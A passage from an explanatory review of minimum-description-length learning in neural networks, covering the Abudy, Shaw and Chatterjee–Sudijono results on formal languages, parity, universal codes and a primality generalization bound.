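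The Toy-English result is a clearer mistake. The 414-bit network assigns zero probability to a symbol that can legitimately come next, so any string where it does come next has an infinite code length. The network's test score is finite only because Abudy and colleagues replaced zeros with 10⁻¹⁰ before scoring. Yet the network encodes the training strings in slightly fewer bits than the reference does (2,232.0 against 2,232.7). The training set contains no evidence of the mistake, so an objective computed only from that set can't correct it.

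Neither result counts against MDL as a strategy for small samples, which is how Grünwald defends it. But finding the MDL solution is not the same as finding the rule behind the data, so when a trained network fails to learn the rule from 500 examples, even a perfect MDL learner might fail too.

### Gradient descent from a correct start

For aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1, Abudy and colleagues had correct networks that used only smooth activation functions, so they could also train them with gradient descent. Starting from the correct weights, they ran 1,000 passes over the data with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty. The encoding of the weights grew from 274 bits to over 5,500 on aⁿbⁿ, from 599 to about 20,000 on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and from 148 to about 4,900 on Dyck-1.

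Most of this growth probably reflects the code more than the networks. A single small training step turns a weight of 1/10 into a number with many digits, and the fraction code has to encode all of them. If rounding the weights back would not hurt the predictions, the effective description length grew much less.

The test scores are more informative. Without a penalty, their distance from the best possible score grew only from 0.1% to 0.2% on aⁿbⁿ and from 0.8% to 1.0% on Dyck-1. With an L1 or L2 penalty, it reached 4% to 5% on Dyck-1. So the ordinary loss lets a network drift slowly away from the correct solution, and the penalties push it away faster. Abudy and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can't repair a flawed objective, and that its successes may come from only partly minimizing the wrong loss.

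### Codes that can reward any regularity

The fraction code rewards round weights and small networks, but not other kinds of regularity, such as the waves in the addition network, whose values a short formula could generate. Shaw and colleagues looked for a code that would reward any regularity a program can describe.

A two-part code is universal if its shortest description of any dataset is at most a constant longer than the shortest description under any other two-part code. The constant can't depend on the data. A code has this property if its models can compute every computable function and if, for each function, at least one model that computes it has a description no longer than the function's shortest program, again up to a constant.

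A single Transformer can't compute every function, because it has a fixed number of layers and a limited input length. Shaw and colleagues therefore used a family of ever larger Transformers, constructed as follows:

1. They choose a universal Turing machine.
2. They set the weights so that the layers imitate this machine. More layers let it run for longer.
3. They write the program into extra tokens in front of the input, one bit per token. More tokens leave room for longer programs.
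4. They choose a code that charges one bit for each bit of the program and nothing that grows with the size of the network.

As the Transformers grow, the shortest description under this code approaches the program bound, up to a constant. But nobody could train with it, because it gives zero probability to all weights that don't imitate the Turing machine. Shaw and colleagues proved the same property for a variational code that gradient descent can optimize. Its prior for each group of weights is a trainable mixture of Gaussians. The proof requires all layers to share weights, so that extra layers add no bits. Tokens beyond the end of the program also add none, because their posterior can equal the prior.

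They also found that familiar compression methods come close to the ideal. If the sender rounds the weights, shares them between layers and chooses how many extra tokens to use, the bound on the network's length is the program's length plus the logarithm of the maximum number of tokens. Without these three steps, the bound grows with the size of the network, whatever the network computes.

Shaw and colleagues describe several limits to the guarantees. The constant includes the bits needed to describe the machinery that imitates a Turing machine, and it matters less only as datasets become more complex. Imitating a Turing machine also makes poor use of Transformers' strengths, such as parallel calculation. The theorem applies to the minimum code length, which training may never reach.

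### Parity

The parity experiment tested whether training reaches that minimum. Shaw and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 binary digits, each labeled by whether it has an odd number of 1s, and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 digits. A plain list of the training labels takes 100 kbit. The hand-made solution reads one digit per layer and flips a stored bit at each 1, so it needs at least 40 layers for the longest strings. The Transformer had 42.

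The table compares this solution with networks trained from random weights. "Ordinary" is the cross-entropy loss, and "code length" is the variational code with the mixture prior. The bits for the weights exclude the prior's parameters.

| Start | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | – | 25 | 56.4% |
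| Random | Code length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Hand-made | Code length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks label every training string correctly. The description using the hand-made network is less than a hundredth as long as a plain list of the data, while the one using the network trained on the code length is 28 times as long as the list. On longer strings, the two networks that started from random weights do little better than guessing.

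In this experiment the problem is the optimizer, which reached a length over 3,000 times that of the hand-made network. The objective ranks the hand-made network far ahead, and that network would win even with far fewer labels, so neither the objective nor the amount of data is to blame. The results in the table used Adam, a standard optimizer. Plain stochastic gradient descent did worse, with 2.4 million bits for the weights and 158,000 bits for the labels, more than the plain list.

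The starting point may have contributed. Shaw and colleagues found that the networks fitted the data only if each weight started with very little noise, so training began at a long description and had to shorten it. They didn't test other starting points exhaustively.

To find out what goes wrong, they studied a much smaller network, with 16 hidden units, that copies four binary digits from its input to its output. The best run from random weights reached a total of 337 bits, compared with 99 for the hand-made weights. The prior had three Gaussians, but in the trained network these had merged into one broad peak, while the hand-made solution had narrow peaks at a few separate values.

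Separate peaks save many bits, which is why Hinton and van Camp had suggested priors made of several Gaussians. The hand-made network has 148 weights, of which 120 are 0, 20 are −10 and 8 are 20. A code that charges each value according to its frequency needs only 0.3 bits for a zero, 2.9 for a −10 and 4.2 for a 20, or about 128 bits in all. (The measured 99 bits are lower still, perhaps because some of the weights don't need to be exact.)

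Shaw and colleagues offer the merged prior as one possible cause of the gaps. They observed the merged prior in the small network but not in the parity Transformer. A bad prior could plausibly explain why the small network's description was 3.4 times as long as the hand-made one, but the parity Transformer's factor of over 3,000 probably has other causes too. The parity network has to find an algorithm that passes a bit along through 40 layers, and a better prior would shorten that algorithm's description without helping gradient descent find it.

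The experiment is also weak evidence about the theorem. The hand-made solution doesn't simulate a Turing machine or use the extra tokens, and a parity task is far from the limit of large models and complex data where the guarantee applies.

### Learning primes with a perfect MDL learner

*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2024) shows what a learner would achieve if it found the shortest network for data labeled by a short program. The main example is deciding whether a number is prime.

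Their programs use a small language with addition, comparisons, if statements and for loops. They show how to turn any such program into a feedforward network. Each variable becomes a unit and most statements become one or two layers. To test whether a whole number x is zero, for instance, two layers calculate

r(x + 1) + r(x − 1) − 2r(x),

where r(x), the output of one unit, is x for positive x and zero otherwise. This comes to 1 if x is 0, and to 0 for every other whole number. A for loop becomes a block of identical layers, repeated often enough for the longest possible loop, with a switch that makes the block do nothing once the loop is over.

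The network's description is a string of symbols in which one copy and a count can replace a repeated stretch, so a loop takes few symbols however many times it runs. If the program has L statements and V variables, and no variable ever exceeds B, the description's length is at most a constant times L³V² log B.

The shortest network that fits the data can't be longer than the network made from the program, so the counting argument for short rules applies to it. The learner's average error on new examples is therefore at most

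C · L³V² ln B / n,

where n is the number of training examples and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the program. The learner doesn't need to know that the labels have anything to do with primes.

The primality program checks whether any product of two numbers between 2 and x equals x. For numbers up to N, it has L = 11, V = 9 and B = N², so the MDL learner's error is at most proportional to ln N / n. About one number in ln N is prime, so a learner that always answers "not prime" has an error of 1/ln N. The MDL learner has a lower error once n is well above (ln N)².

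For numbers up to a billion, (ln N)² is only about 430, but the bound's constant includes L³V², which is about 108,000. With C = 1, the bound requires about 93 million examples, or 9% of the numbers in the range. For numbers up to a million, it requires 41 million examples, which is more than the range contains. The bound is informative only for very large ranges, although Chatterjee and Sudijono expect a more careful count to shrink the L³V² factor, because most of the weights only copy variables from one layer to the next.

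The network with the shortest description can also be impossible to run in practice. The primality program has three nested loops, one for multiplication, and the construction repeats each loop B + 1 times. For numbers up to 100, B is 10,000, so the innermost block appears about a trillion times in a row. The description stays short because its length depends on how long the repetition count is to write, not on how long the network takes to run.

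Finding the shortest network is also infeasible, because this code has ten symbols, which gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 symbols to search. The theorem therefore describes what the objective would produce with a perfect optimizer, and the parity experiment shows that existing optimizers can fall far short of that, even on a problem with an 870-bit answer.

Chatterjee and Sudijono extend the result to wrong labels. If a fraction ρ of the training labels is corrupted and the network has to fit them all, its error on new examples is at most proportional to ρ, plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. Like other guarantees from short descriptions, this one holds only for examples from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover numbers above N. On aⁿbⁿ and parity, the trained networks failed precisely on strings longer than those they had seen.
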